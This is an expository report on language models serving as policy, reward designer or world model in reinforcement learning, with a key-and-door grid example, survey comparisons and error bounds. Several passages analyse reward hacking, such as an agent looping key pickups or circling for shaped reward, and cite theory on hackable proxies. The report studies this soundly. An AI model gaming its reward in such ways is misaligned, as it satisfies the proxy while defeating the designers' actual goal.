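# Language models in reinforcement learning as policy, reward designer and world model

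## The parts of a reinforcement learning problem and where a language model fits

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An agent, which may control a robot, a game character or a web browser, takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. Over many attempts the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Combined with neural networks, the method has had some large successes, such as the Deep Q-Networks of 2015, which reached human level on Atari games from raw pixels. Its well-known weaknesses include the huge number of trials an agent needs, the difficulty of writing a good reward function and the tendency of trained agents to fail in unfamiliar settings (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

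A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The training text contains much information about how the world works. An untrained agent has to discover by chance that keys open doors, whereas a language model can state this when asked. Researchers have used this knowledge in three ways. The language model can choose the actions, supply the reward that the agent trains on, or predict what an action will lead to. These three uses follow from how the field defines a decision problem.

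### The Markov decision process

The standard description of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ) of states, actions, transition function, reward function and discount factor. One example is a small puzzle based on DoorKey, a task from the grid-world library MiniGrid, in which an agent must fetch a key, open a locked door and reach a goal in the next room.

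```
#######
#K.#..#
#..D.G#
#A.#..#
#######
```

A is the agent, K the key, D the door, G the goal and # a wall. Column and row numbers begin at 0 in the top left corner, so the agent starts at column 1, row 3, facing up.

S is the set of possible states, each specifying the agent's position and direction, where the key is, and whether the door is open. A is the set of MiniGrid's seven actions (left, right, forward, pickup, drop, toggle, done). The transition function T(s′|s,a) gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. Transitions here are deterministic. Toggle opens the locked door if the agent faces it while carrying the key, and otherwise the door stays locked. The reward function R(s,a) gives the reward for each step. In the key-and-door grids of *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), the agent earns nothing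 for the key or the door, and 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) for reaching the goal.

The shortest solution takes eight actions: forward, pickup, right, forward, toggle, then forward three times. With a limit of 100 steps it earns 0.928. (Because the payment depends on elapsed time, the step count belongs to the state as well.)

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from that step on, each discounted by its delay: Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. With γ = 0.99, the eight-step policy has a value of 0.99⁷ × 0.928, or about 0.865, at the start, 0.883 once the agent holds the key and 0.910 once the door is open. The value rises as the agent progresses, even though the only reward comes at the end, and a learner has to work out the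 intermediate values from that one reward.

Often the agent sees only part of the state. In MiniGrid, the agent normally sees a 7 × 7 patch, so two different positions can look identical. Researchers call this a partially observable MDP, and a good policy has to use past observations as well as the current one.

### Learning with and without a model

Under the best policy the values satisfy Bellman's equation, where the sum runs over the possible next states:

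V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

An agent that knows R and T can compute the solution for a small grid without acting in the environment. Usually the agent knows neither, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two ways to proceed.

Model-free methods learn the values or the policy directly from sampled steps. Temporal-difference learning moves V(s) towards r + γV(s′) after each step, so the goal's value spreads backwards through the states. This spread starts only after the agent first reaches the goal. An agent that picks among the seven actions at random produces the exact eight-step solution about once in 5.8 million attempts (7⁸), though longer routes also reach the goal. *ASK in the Dark* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy on an 8 × 8 DoorKey for two million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common model-free algorithm,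 and the policy solved 89 of 100 test episodes.

Model-based methods first estimate T and R from experience and then plan using the estimate. Their advantage is sample efficiency. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose joints wear out in real trials but not in simulated ones. However, a wrong estimate produces wrong plans, and the errors accumulate over long simulations.

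### Three places for a text generator

Formally, a language model is a probability distribution over text given other text. It generates an output y from a prompt x one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so p(y|x) = Π p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁). The output may be a word, a number, a description of a room or a Python program.

In an MDP, the environment supplies the states and actions, and the discount factor is a setting. That leaves the transition function T and the reward function R, which define the problem, and the policy π, which solves it. Each takes a situation as input and returns something a person could write down, so a language model can stand in for any of them. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) shows the similarity between two of them in its notation, where the policy maps the recent history to an action and the world model maps that history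 and the action to a next state. Surveys also divide the field in other ways (Cao and colleagues count four roles), but world model, reward designer and policy correspond directly to T, R and π.

| Role | Input | Output | When the language model runs | Left for learning or search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, for π(a∣s) | State, goal, legal actions | An action, or a program that picks actions | At every decision; beforehand only, if it writes a program | Nothing, or fine-tuning |
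| Reward designer, for R(s,a) | Task description, states | A score, a preference or a reward program | Before or during training | Finding the behaviour |
| World model, for T(s′∣s,a) | State and candidate action | The next state, or a simulator program | Many times per decision; beforehand only, if it writes a program | Search, or training inside the simulation |

In every role, someone has to put the state into a form that the model or program using it can read. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark for sequential decisions, presents the same key-and-door state as a text grid, as plain sentences, as a dictionary of objects with positions, and as numeric arrays. Sentences suit a language model, a program needs something like the dictionary, and a conventional neural policy can take the arrays as input.

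### The language model as policy

For the small grid, a prompt might read:

> You control an agent in a grid. The legal actions are left, right, forward, pickup, drop, toggle and done. Pickup takes an object directly ahead. Toggle opens a locked door directly ahead if you hold the key. You are at column 1, row 3, facing up, with empty hands. The key is at column 1, row 1, the door is at column 3, row 2, and the goal is at column 5, row 2. Reply with one action.

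A correct output is "forward". A wrapper program passes that word to the environment, writes the new state into the prompt and calls the model again. If every choice is right, the task takes eight calls in all. This requires no learning. The prompts that Monteiro and colleagues wrote for DoorKey have much the same structure, with a few worked examples and a strict output format added.

To act as a policy, a language model needs its text mapped to legal actions. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) describes a projection step that converts free output into a member of the action set. This works for "move forward" but not for "go and get the key", which is sensible advice that corresponds to no single action. The robotics system SayCan instead chooses from a list of available actions, so its output is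 always legal. The language model scores each action against the goal, and the system multiplies that score by a learned estimate of whether the action can succeed from the current state.

A policy also needs enough information about its situation. Monteiro and colleagues consulted a small language model only when their PPO policy was uncertain. When the prompt contained just the current view, the language model almost always chose the action PPO had proposed. They then added a map of explored cells and the recent history to the prompt, and let the model write a few words of reasoning. Success on DoorKey rose from 89 to 93 episodes in 100, a difference that could be due to chance, but on a navigation task with four rooms it rose from 53 to 70.

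Speed is the remaining constraint. With a standard transformer, the usual architecture for language models, the computation needed for each new action grows with the length of the history, so an episode of T steps takes time proportional to T². One solution is to have the model write the policy as code. Once the program works, it can run without the language model. For example, *Code-Driven Planning in Grid Worlds with Large Language Models* (2025) prompts a model for a general strategy for any valid Door Key grid, rather than a move for a particular grid.

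### The language model as reward designer

Here the language model never touches the controls. It supplies the numbers, and an ordinary learner such as PPO finds the behaviour that maximises them. Suppose the prompt describes the task, lists the fields of the state (`holding`, `door`, `at_goal`) and requests a Python function that rewards progress. A plausible output is:

```python
def reward(s, a, s2):
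    r = 0.0
    if s.holding != "key" and s2.holding == "key":
        r += 0.1
    if s.door != "open" and s2.door == "open":
        r += 0.1
    if s2.at_goal:
        r += 1.0
    return r
```

This is reward shaping, which gives the learner small rewards on the way to a distant goal. The learner now has to find only two correct actions, rather than eight, to get its first reward.

An agent can also exploit the function by picking up the key, dropping it and picking it up again until time runs out. Over 100 steps, with γ = 0.99, that loop has a return of about 3.2, against 1.1 for walking straight to the goal. A competent learner will find the loop, which is a small example of reward hacking. One fix is to track the stage of the task. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) does this for a similar puzzle, using a small state machine that moves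 from "no key" to "key in hand" to "door open". If the machine never returns to an earlier state, the agent gets each bonus only once.

Code is one of several possible outputs. Klissarov and colleagues also let the model write a score directly, measured how close an observation lies to the goal description in the model's internal representation, and collected preferences by having the model pick which of two observations shows more progress. A separate reward function r then learns from many such preferences, assuming that the probability of preferring o₁ to o₂ is exp r(o₁) / (exp r(o₁) + exp r(o₂)). In a grid world with a key, a door and a goal, the learned function marked picking up the key and opening the door as important, and an agent trained on it reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps required with the goal reward alone.

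A reward designer therefore needs a task description, a view of the state and a learner with an environment to practise in. The kind of view it needs depends on its output. The function above is useless if the environment provides only camera images and no `holding` field, whereas a preference can be based on images or captions. The number of calls to the language model also depends on the output. Scoring every step of a two-million-step training run directly would take two million calls, while a preference dataset takes one call per pair and a reward program perhaps a handful. In all three cases, the agent acts without the language model after training.

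### The language model as world model

A prompt for this role contains a state and a proposed action:

> The agent is at column 2, row 2, facing right, and holds the key. The door at column 3, row 2 is locked. Action: toggle. Describe the next state.

The correct output repeats the description with the door open. This prediction alone doesn't establish whether toggle is a good action. To choose an action, a planner has to chain such predictions into rollouts and compare their end states. It needs a way to score those states, which may be the known reward, a learned value or another call to a language model. WebDreamer, a system for web tasks that van Duijn and colleagues describe, uses language models to propose candidate actions, simulate their results and score them, so a single agent can combine several roles.

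Planning with a language model as the world model takes many calls. A planner that compares M action sequences of length H needs M × H predictions per decision, so 50 sequences of eight steps take 400 calls for one move. This is why researchers are interested in code world models, where the language model writes the transition function as a program and the planner runs it. Van Duijn and colleagues contrast WebDreamer, where the language model simulates the world, with WorldCoder, where it builds a simulation. A program runs fast, and researchers can test it against recorded transitions before trusting it.

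Testing matters because a planner will favor a plan that looks better only because the model is wrong. Suppose the model predicts that the toggle action opens the door even without the key. The planner will then skip the key, since that plan takes seven steps instead of eight, and the locked door will stop the real agent. A world model also needs a state that can be described in words or data structures. If the agent has seen only the left-hand room, the prompt can't include the goal's position, and any prediction about the far side of the door is a guess.

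### Reinforcement learning for language models

Everything so far uses a language model to help solve a decision problem. Developers also routinely do the reverse and use reinforcement learning to train the language model itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes text generation as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually arrives only when the response is complete. The transition function just appends the token. The language model is already a policy, and training adjusts its weights to make high-reward text more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

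The two lines of work overlap when the model's text is an action in an outside environment, such as the grid with its keys and doors, rather than an essay or a chat reply. A developer can run the language model as the policy on many copies of the grid, record the return G that follows each action, and compute an advantage (G − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the returns in the batch. Training then raises the probability of the tokens that produced actions with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, resulting in a fine-tuned policy. If every episode in the batch fails, all the returns are equal and training gets no useful signal. The starting model must therefore succeed at least occasionally, which its pretraining makes likely.

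*Reinforcement Learning* gives a small example in which a model with four billion parameters has four turns to guess a number between 1 and 10, with hints of "higher" or "lower". After 20 training steps of 32 episodes each, its average reward had risen from 0.8 to 1.0 and its output had shrunk from about 900 to 500 tokens per turn. The number of turns stayed near three because the model could do binary search before training. Reinforcement learning refined this existing strategy, though a game this simple leaves little room for anything else.

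Language models can also serve as reward designer and world model in such training. In *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a pretrained language model is the starting policy, and a judge with access to the correct solution supplies reward scores and written feedback. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains a language model to predict the next state and rewards it according to how similar its prediction is to the real state.

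## How surveys divide the field

The roles of policy, reward designer and world model follow from the definition of an MDP. Surveys usually start instead from a collection of published papers and sort them according to the survey's own question, so the same system can appear under quite different headings. The robotics system SayCan, for example, is classified as a decision-maker in one survey, a planner in another, and a combination of two separately trained models in a third.

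### What the language model does for the learner

Cao and colleagues sort methods by the language model's role in the loop between agent and environment. They limit the field to pretrained models that assist a reinforcement learner, and identify four roles. An information processor turns observations or instructions into a form the learner can use more easily. A reward designer supplies the reward. A decision-maker produces actions itself or guides another policy, for example by shortening its list of candidate actions. A generator produces simulated experience or explains in words why a policy acted as it did.

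The generator category oddly combines simulated experience, which an agent can train on, with explanations, which are for a human supervisor. The simulation half also fits the survey's own definition poorly. Most of its examples, such as IRIS and TransDreamer, are transformers that learned to predict what happens in Atari games or other visual environments. They share an architecture with language models but have no knowledge from text. Dynalang fits better because it predicts future text as well as images.

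For rewards, Cao and colleagues draw a distinction between implicit and explicit reward models. With an implicit reward model, a pretrained model produces the number itself. It may answer a prompt, or the system may measure how well an observation matches a description of the goal. One of their examples uses CLIP, a model that maps images and text into the same vector space. Given an image o, a goal description l and a set L of alternative descriptions, the method computes

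p(l | o) = exp(f(o)·g(l)/τ) / Σ exp(f(o)·g(l′)/τ)

where f and g are the image and text encoders, the sum runs over every l′ in L, and the temperature τ sets how sharply the probability responds to differences in similarity. The agent gets a reward of 1 if p is at least some threshold β, and 0 otherwise.

With an explicit reward model, the language model writes the reward function as a program, like the one for the key and door. In Eureka, another of their examples, a language model reads the environment's source code and a task description, then writes several candidate programs. The system trains an agent on each, scores the results, and returns the best program and its results to the language model for another round. A person can read such a program and may notice, for instance, that it rewards picking up the same key twice. An implicit model has no program to read, so a designer has to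 find the same error by looking at which behaviour scores well.

*The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh et al., 2024) sorts papers by which model helps which. RL4LLM covers reinforcement learning that improves a language model. LLM4RL covers language models that help train a reinforcement learning agent on a task that is not inherently about language. In RL+LLM, which includes SayCan, developers train the two models independently and then combine them to plan. The language model typically plans over skills that the agent has learned. Of the survey's 24 papers, ten are RL4LLM, ten are LLM4RL and four are RL+LLM.

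Pternea and colleagues then split LLM4RL by the component that the language model assists or replaces: the reward (four papers), the goal (two) or the policy (four). This is nearly a division by parts of the MDP, but their taxonomy tree has no branch for the transition function, which their definition of an MDP includes. They nevertheless describe the tree as exhaustive for the studies within their scope.

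*The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) also covers vision-language models, which take images as well as text. It divides the models' roles into agent, planner and reward. An agent chooses actions, with its weights either fine-tuned or frozen. A planner breaks a task into subgoals, all at once or one at a time. A reward model either writes reward code or outputs a score, which is much the same distinction that Cao and colleagues make.

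Schoepp and colleagues include world models in a short list of approaches that don't fit their categories. Their example is KALM, which uses a language model to generate imaginary trajectories for an agent to learn from. The survey's main table labels everything the language model does in each of 34 methods, and only one, ICPI, has the world model label. ICPI uses a frozen language model both to choose actions and to simulate their results, and bases its choices on the simulated returns. The survey puts ICPI in its agent category.

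Two other surveys use longer lists. One of them, *Forging Agentic AI* (Kim, Kim and Jung, 2025), matches seven kinds of integration to the difficulties they address, such as sparse rewards or large action spaces. The seven are reward design, exploration, planning, state representation, action selection, policy learning and generalization. World models are not among them, though the survey's applications include EnvGen, which trains agents in environments generated by a language model.

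*Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2026) classifies 125 works by their effect on the learning process. In this scheme, a planner matters because it changes which trajectories the agent explores, and a verifier (a model that checks steps or results) because it changes which updates the learner relies on. The six categories are trajectory prior shaping, supervision restructuring, world construction, search hybrids, data augmentation and tool-memory mediation. World construction has its own category because simulated experience changes the data that the learner trains on.

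### The closest matches to policy, reward and world model

The surveys whose divisions are closest to this report's cover language model agents, where there is often no separate learner to assist. Li (2024), in *A Review of Prominent Paradigms for LLM-Based Agents*, sorts by the role that a prompt gives the model: policy, evaluator or dynamic model. The policy may be an actor, which returns one action for the current state, or a planner, which returns a sequence of actions. The evaluator gives feedback on actions, states or whole attempts. The dynamic model is a world model that typically predicts one next state, whereas a conventional transition function gives a probability for each possible next state.

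Li also tabulates which methods need which roles. A basic agent needs only a policy. Tree-of-Thoughts, which explores a tree of partial solutions, adds an evaluator to decide which branch to extend. Only methods that simulate, mostly with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), use all three roles. In each simulated step, the policy proposes actions, the evaluator scores them, and the dynamic model predicts the result of the top-scoring one.

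The evaluator corresponds only roughly to the reward designer. Its output guides a search or goes back into the policy's prompt as advice. A reward designer's output trains another policy, which may then run without any language model. An evaluator's error about one state may cause one bad decision, but the same error in a reward function can train an agent to keep making bad decisions.

*A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025), a later survey, follows the MDP even more closely, but with a value function in place of the reward, which it treats as part of the task. The roles it names are policy, value function and transition model. It counts eight ways to implement the policy, 14 for the value function and two for the transition model. The last number is probably small partly because many of the tasks are reasoning problems, such as mathematics questions, where the next state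 is just the old text with a new thought appended, so a program can produce it without predicting anything.

The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues describes how one language model can fill all three roles in the reinforcement learning loop. It treats the model as a function from a prompt to an answer. The model can be prompted for an action, as part of the agent, or for the next state or the reward of a state, as part of the environment. The textbook presents these roles as possibilities, but classifies the literature by agent style rather than by role. The five styles differ in how the model is prompted and trained: a plain query, examples in the prompt, worked reasoning steps, self-reflection, and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

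No survey appears to use policy, reward designer and world model as its complete list of roles. Li's survey comes closest, with an evaluator or a value function in place of the reward designer. Several surveys approach the three-part division in different ways, but it is best understood as a consequence of the MDP rather than as the field's agreed taxonomy.

### Sorting by training instead of role

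*Grounding Open-Domain Knowledge from LLMs to Real-World Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2025) covers about 40 papers, mostly from 2022 to 2024. Its top-level division is by whether a method fine-tunes the language model, rather than by the model's role. "Grounding" here means connecting a model's general knowledge to the states, actions and rewards of a particular task.

One training-free category, for methods that guide a model with instructions, includes very different systems. Inner Monologue plans for a robot and revises the plan after feedback, Voyager writes programs to play Minecraft, and Reward-Self-Align writes and refines reward functions. Schoepp and colleagues instead list Reward-Self-Align under reward and Inner Monologue under planner.

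The division is still useful to a developer who can call a model but can't change its weights, and it combines easily with a division by role. In the table by Schoepp and colleagues, six of the 13 agents rely on fine-tuning, while nearly all of the 21 planners and reward models are frozen. This is probably because a policy gets direct feedback on its own actions, whereas a developer has to train a whole agent on a reward function to learn whether it works.

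### How the categories line up

The table matches each of the three functions of the MDP to the nearest category in each survey. Some matches are loose, especially where a category describes an effect on learning.

| Survey | Sorts by | Policy, π | Reward, R | Transition function, T | Outside the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Function in the agent–environment loop | Decision-maker | Reward designer | Generator (simulation) | Information processor; generator (explanation) |
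| Pternea and colleagues | Which model helps which | LLM4RL policy; RL+LLM | LLM4RL reward | None | RL4LLM; LLM4RL goal may be π or R |
| Schoepp and colleagues | Role of the pretrained model | Agent; planner | Reward | None; KALM listed separately | Trajectory selection; skill discovery |
| Kim and colleagues | Component and difficulty addressed | Policy learning; action selection; planning | Reward design | None | State representation; exploration; generalization |
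| Shahnazari and colleagues | Effect on learning | Trajectory prior shaping | Supervision restructuring | World construction | Search hybrids; data augmentation; tools and memory |
| Li, survey of agents | Role given by the prompt | Policy | Evaluator | Dynamic model | None |
| Li, survey of search | Component used to solve an MDP | Policy | Value function, loosely | Transition model | None |
| van Duijn and colleagues, three prompts | Place in the learning loop | Action prompt | Reward prompt | Next-state prompt | The five agent styles are a separate division |
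| *Grounding Open-Domain Knowledge from LLMs to Real-World Reinforcement Learning Tasks* | Whether the weights change | Either category | Either category | No separate category | Not applicable |

### Hard cases

A subgoal planner outputs something like "get the key, open the door, go to the goal" and leaves the individual steps to another controller. Li counts such a planner as a kind of policy, Schoepp and colleagues give planners their own role, and Pternea and colleagues have a branch for goals. Where the planner belongs depends on how the rest of the system uses the subgoal. If a controller receives "get the key" as an instruction, the language model is choosing actions, though larger ones, and belongs under π. If a learner instead earns a bonus for reaching the key, the language model is changing R.

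ELLM illustrates why surveys disagree, since it rewards an agent for reaching goals that a language model suggests. Pternea and colleagues classify it under goal, while Schoepp and colleagues classify it under reward and also label it as planning. Reward is the better category because the suggested goals affect the agent through the reward.

Some subgoal lists are called world models. Cao and colleagues describe a Minecraft system in which a language model writes an "abstract world model", a guess at the sequence of subgoals needed to craft an item. The agent then checks and corrects the guess by playing. Such a list contains some information about T, for instance that a pickaxe has to come before iron. But it can't predict the next state after an arbitrary action, so a planner couldn't run rollouts in it. It is closer to π because it is used to guide exploration.

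Text encoders are harder to fit into the three roles. HELM, one of the information processors that Cao and colleagues describe, passes an agent's past observations through a frozen language model to get a compact vector, which the policy network takes as input along with the current view. In the key-and-door grid, this vector could help the agent remember a key that is no longer visible. The language model falls outside the three roles because it changes how the agent represents the state, rather than choosing an action, scoring a step or predicting a state. The same kind of encoder becomes a reward designer when its output is compared with a goal description to produce a reward, as in the CLIP example.

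The same category includes translators, which also mostly fall outside the three roles. A model that rewrites a user's request in a fixed task language prepares input for a separate policy. But Cao and colleagues also mention RLang, a formal language that can express policies, plans, reward functions and transition functions. When a language model translates advice into RLang, the model's role depends on which of these the advice describes.

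Value estimators produce a score, so they resemble reward designers. However, a value covers the whole return, not just one step, so it depends on R, T and the policy. A planner can simulate a few steps ahead and use the value to estimate the return from the remaining steps.

Confusing value with reward can lead an agent to learn the wrong behaviour. In the key-and-door grid, the value is high once the door is open because the goal is close. An agent that received this value as its reward at every step would collect more by waiting at the open door than by reaching the goal, which ends the rewards. A value estimator should therefore be classed separately from R, as an aid to planning or learning, and counts as a reward designer only when a system converts its estimates into rewards. Some systems make this separation explicit. *A Survey on Robotics with Foundation Models* (2024) describes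 one called FAC, which takes separate prior knowledge about values, rewards and the policy from pretrained models.

A language model can also write a program that acts as the policy. Kim and colleagues put "Policy as Code" under policy learning. Schoepp and colleagues put RLingua under agent, although its language model writes rule-based robot controllers that guide the training of a learned policy. Both placements make sense if the category describes what the output does, since the program maps states to actions, but they can mislead readers who take "agent" to mean that the language model runs at every step.

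Cao and colleagues' distinction between implicit and explicit reward models solves this problem. The language model either gives the reward itself (implicit) or writes a program that computes it (explicit). They apply the distinction only to rewards, but it also works for policies and world models. It separates two questions that many survey categories mix: which function the language model supplies, and whether the model has to run each time that function is used.

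### What a survey can and can't show

Surveys are good evidence of what researchers have tried and what they call it. Their terms also appear in later work. For example, *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which proposes a training method, presents earlier research under the headings "reward designers" and "decision makers", two of the four roles in Cao and colleagues' survey.

World models look rare in two of these surveys, partly because of the rules for including papers. Pternea and colleagues have no branch for world models among their 24 papers, and Schoepp and colleagues have one such label among their 34 methods. Pternea and colleagues required the reinforcement learning agent, rather than the language model, to perform the task. Schoepp and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work with pretrained models from June 2020 (the month of GPT-3's release) or later, and focused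 on methods that use rewards to optimize a policy. Both surveys would probably exclude the web-task planner WebDreamer because it has no separate learner. Li's surveys include prompted agents of this kind, and both have a category for predicting the next state.

Loose inclusion criteria can make a topic look better studied than it is. Cao and colleagues cite many papers on world models largely because they included transformers trained on game images. A reader who counted those papers would overestimate how much researchers knew in 2024 about language models as simulators.

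The dates a survey covers also affect its categories, though this effect is hard to separate from that of the sorting criterion. Shahnazari and colleagues searched work from 2022 to 2026 and gave world construction its own category, which suggests that there was more of it to classify by then. The category could also result from their choice to sort work by its effect on learning, since simulated data clearly has one. They excluded agents that use a language model without a clear link to learning, so even this larger collection leaves out many systems that only plan.

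These surveys can't establish which role works best. Cao and colleagues report that one reward-design method handled 90% of its robot tasks, against 50% for a baseline. They also report success rates above 85% for a method in which a language model plans and a learned policy carries out the plan. They add that the world-model agent IRIS beat humans on 10 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play. These results come from different tasks, models and baselines, so the 90% figure isn't evidence that reward design works better than planning. Cao and colleagues compare their four roles directly only in qualitative terms, listing the strengths and limitations of each.

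Shahnazari and colleagues point out that two systems with similar returns may fail in different ways. One that relies on a planner may fail when a new task calls for different subgoals, and one that relies on a verifier may fail when the agent learns to exploit the verifier's score. To compare roles fairly, an experimenter would have to change only the role, keeping the task, language model and computing budget fixed, and test the agents under conditions they had not trained on.

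## What theory says about errors in each role

The same small error by a language model can reduce the return by very different amounts depending on whether it is in the policy, the reward or the world model. Results from reinforcement learning theory, most of which predate large language models, bound this loss. The examples below use rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so no policy can have a return above 1/(1−γ) = 100. Researchers call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of future steps that matter.

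### Three worst-case bounds

Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π from the start state s₀, and let π* be the best policy. Let V*(s) be the value of state s under π*, and Q*(s,a) the return from taking action a in s and following π* afterwards. The loss from a single mistake is then V*(s) − Q*(s,a), which is zero for an optimal action.

Suppose a language model acts as the policy and picks a non-optimal action with probability at most ε in every state. By the performance difference lemma, the total loss is the discounted sum of the individual costs along the path that the flawed policy takes:

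J(π*) − J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ (V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ,aₜ)) ]

The proof replaces Q*(sₜ,aₜ) with R(sₜ,aₜ) + γE[V*(sₜ₊₁)]. All the V* terms except the first then cancel between consecutive steps, leaving V*(s₀) minus the rewards the policy collected. One mistake can reduce the return by at most the maximum return, 1/(1−γ), so the expected loss per step is at most ε/(1−γ). Summing over the discounted steps gives a bound of ε/(1−γ)².

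Now suppose the language model designs the reward, and its reward R̂ differs from the true R by at most ε in every state and for every action. Any given policy's return is then wrong by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ). Let π̂ be the best policy under R̂, and Ĵ the return measured with R̂. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ is the best policy under R̂. Each of the other two is at most ε/(1−γ), so the loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ).

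For a world model, let ε be the largest L1 distance between the predicted and true distributions over next states. The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences in probability, so a distance of ε puts ε/2 of the probability on the wrong states. This changes a policy's value by at most γε/(2(1−γ)) per step. If D is the largest error in the policy's value from any state, then D ≤ γε/(2(1−γ)) + γD, which gives the simulation lemma, D ≤ γε/(2(1−γ)²). By the same three-bracket argument, a planner that finds the best policy in the wrong model loses at most twice this amount, or γε/(1−γ)².

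Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the standard lemma is too pessimistic. Its recursion counts another ε/2 of the probability as misplaced at every step, so the total can eventually exceed 1. They instead tracked how much the real and predicted distributions overlap after t steps, which is at least (1−ε/2)ᵗ. The error in a policy's value is then at most 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε/2)), and they constructed a two-state example that reaches this bound exactly. A similar correction for errors in the policy, counting only the first mistake, gives a bound of ε/((1−γ)(1−γ(1−ε))).

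| Role | What ε measures | Standard bound on loss | With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Chance of a non-optimal action | ε/(1−γ)² | 100 | 50 |
| Reward designer | Error in the reward for one step | 2ε/(1−γ) | 2 | 2 |
| World model | L1 error in the next-state distribution | γε/(1−γ)² | 99 | 66 |

The standard bound on the policy's loss equals the maximum return, so it guarantees nothing, and the world model's bound is almost as weak. Even the sharper versions of these bounds allow a loss of at least half the maximum return. The reward designer's bound of 2 is exact. For example, suppose the true reward is 0.52 per step in one loop and 0.50 in another. A reward function that gives 0.51 in both has an error of 0.01, but an agent using it may settle in the worse loop and lose 0.02 per step forever.

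The three values of ε are in different units. For the policy ε is a probability, and for the reward designer it is an amount of reward, so the table doesn't show that language models work fifty times better as reward designers. We can still compare how the loss grows with the horizon. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the reward bound by 10 and the other two by about 100. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the same contrast between errors in the reward and errors in the model. A wrong action or prediction can put the agent in the wrong place and so affect every later reward, whereas a wrong reward adds an error only to its own step.

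### Why the reward bound is little protection

The bound of 2 is small relative to a maximum return of 100, but many tasks have a much smaller maximum. Suppose a larger version of the key-and-door grid has no step limit, and the goal gives a reward of 1 and can be reached on step 50 at the earliest. The best possible return is then 0.99⁴⁹, or about 0.61. Suppose the reward function also gives 0.01 for every step the agent spends beside the key, as a hint about where to go first. An agent that starts there and walks in circles beside the key gets a return of 0.01/(1−0.99) = 1.0. If it leaves for the goal, it gets about 0.61, plus 0.01 or 0.02 for the first few steps. The optimal policy under this reward therefore never opens the door, and its true return is zero.

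The reward function in this example is never wrong by more than 0.01. The loss of 0.61 is well within the bound of 2, but that bound is larger than the value of the whole task. The goal would be worth more than the loop only if the hint added less than about 0.006 reward per step.

In practice the error may also be much larger in some states than in others. A reward function could be exactly right in 999 of 1,000 states and wrongly give a reward of 1 instead of 0 in the last. Its average error is 0.001, which would look excellent in a test on randomly chosen states. But the bound has to use the largest error, here ε = 1, so it allows a loss of 200, twice the maximum return. Training moves the agent towards states where the reward is too high. If the agent can reach the last state and stay there, the wrong reward is worth up to 100, and a good optimiser will find it. This kind of reward hacking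 has been observed in experiments with language models as reward designers.

The size of the error can also be misleading in the other direction. As a University of Washington problem set asks students to prove, adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. A reward function can therefore be wrong by 0.5 everywhere without causing any loss. (This holds when the process never ends. If reaching the goal ends the episode, a constant bonus gives the agent a reason to put it off.)

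*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) defines a stand-in reward, or proxy, as unhackable if a policy change that raises the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. This would make the proxy completely safe to optimise. If all stochastic policies are allowed and the true reward is not constant, the only unhackable proxies are those that are constant or equivalent to the true reward.

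Let η(s,a) be the discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. The policy's return is Σ η(s,a)R(s,a), which is linear in these visit counts. Two reward functions that rank policies differently correspond to different directions in the space of visit counts, so some small change in the counts must raise one return while lowering the other. A finite set of policies may not include one that makes this change, and Skalse and colleagues proved that useful unhackable proxies always exist for such sets.

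The geometry also explains why a flawed reward may work well at first. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) treated training as a climb through the possible visit counts, which form a solid with flat faces. If the angle between the proxy and true reward is under 90 degrees, the first part of the climb almost always raises both. Once the policy reaches the boundary of the solid, climbing further may raise only the proxy. In 30,400 test cases on small grids, trees and random MDPs, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3%. These experiments used randomly generated reward functions and an exact solver, so the figure doesn't estimate how often a reward written by a language model would fail. Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the fall.

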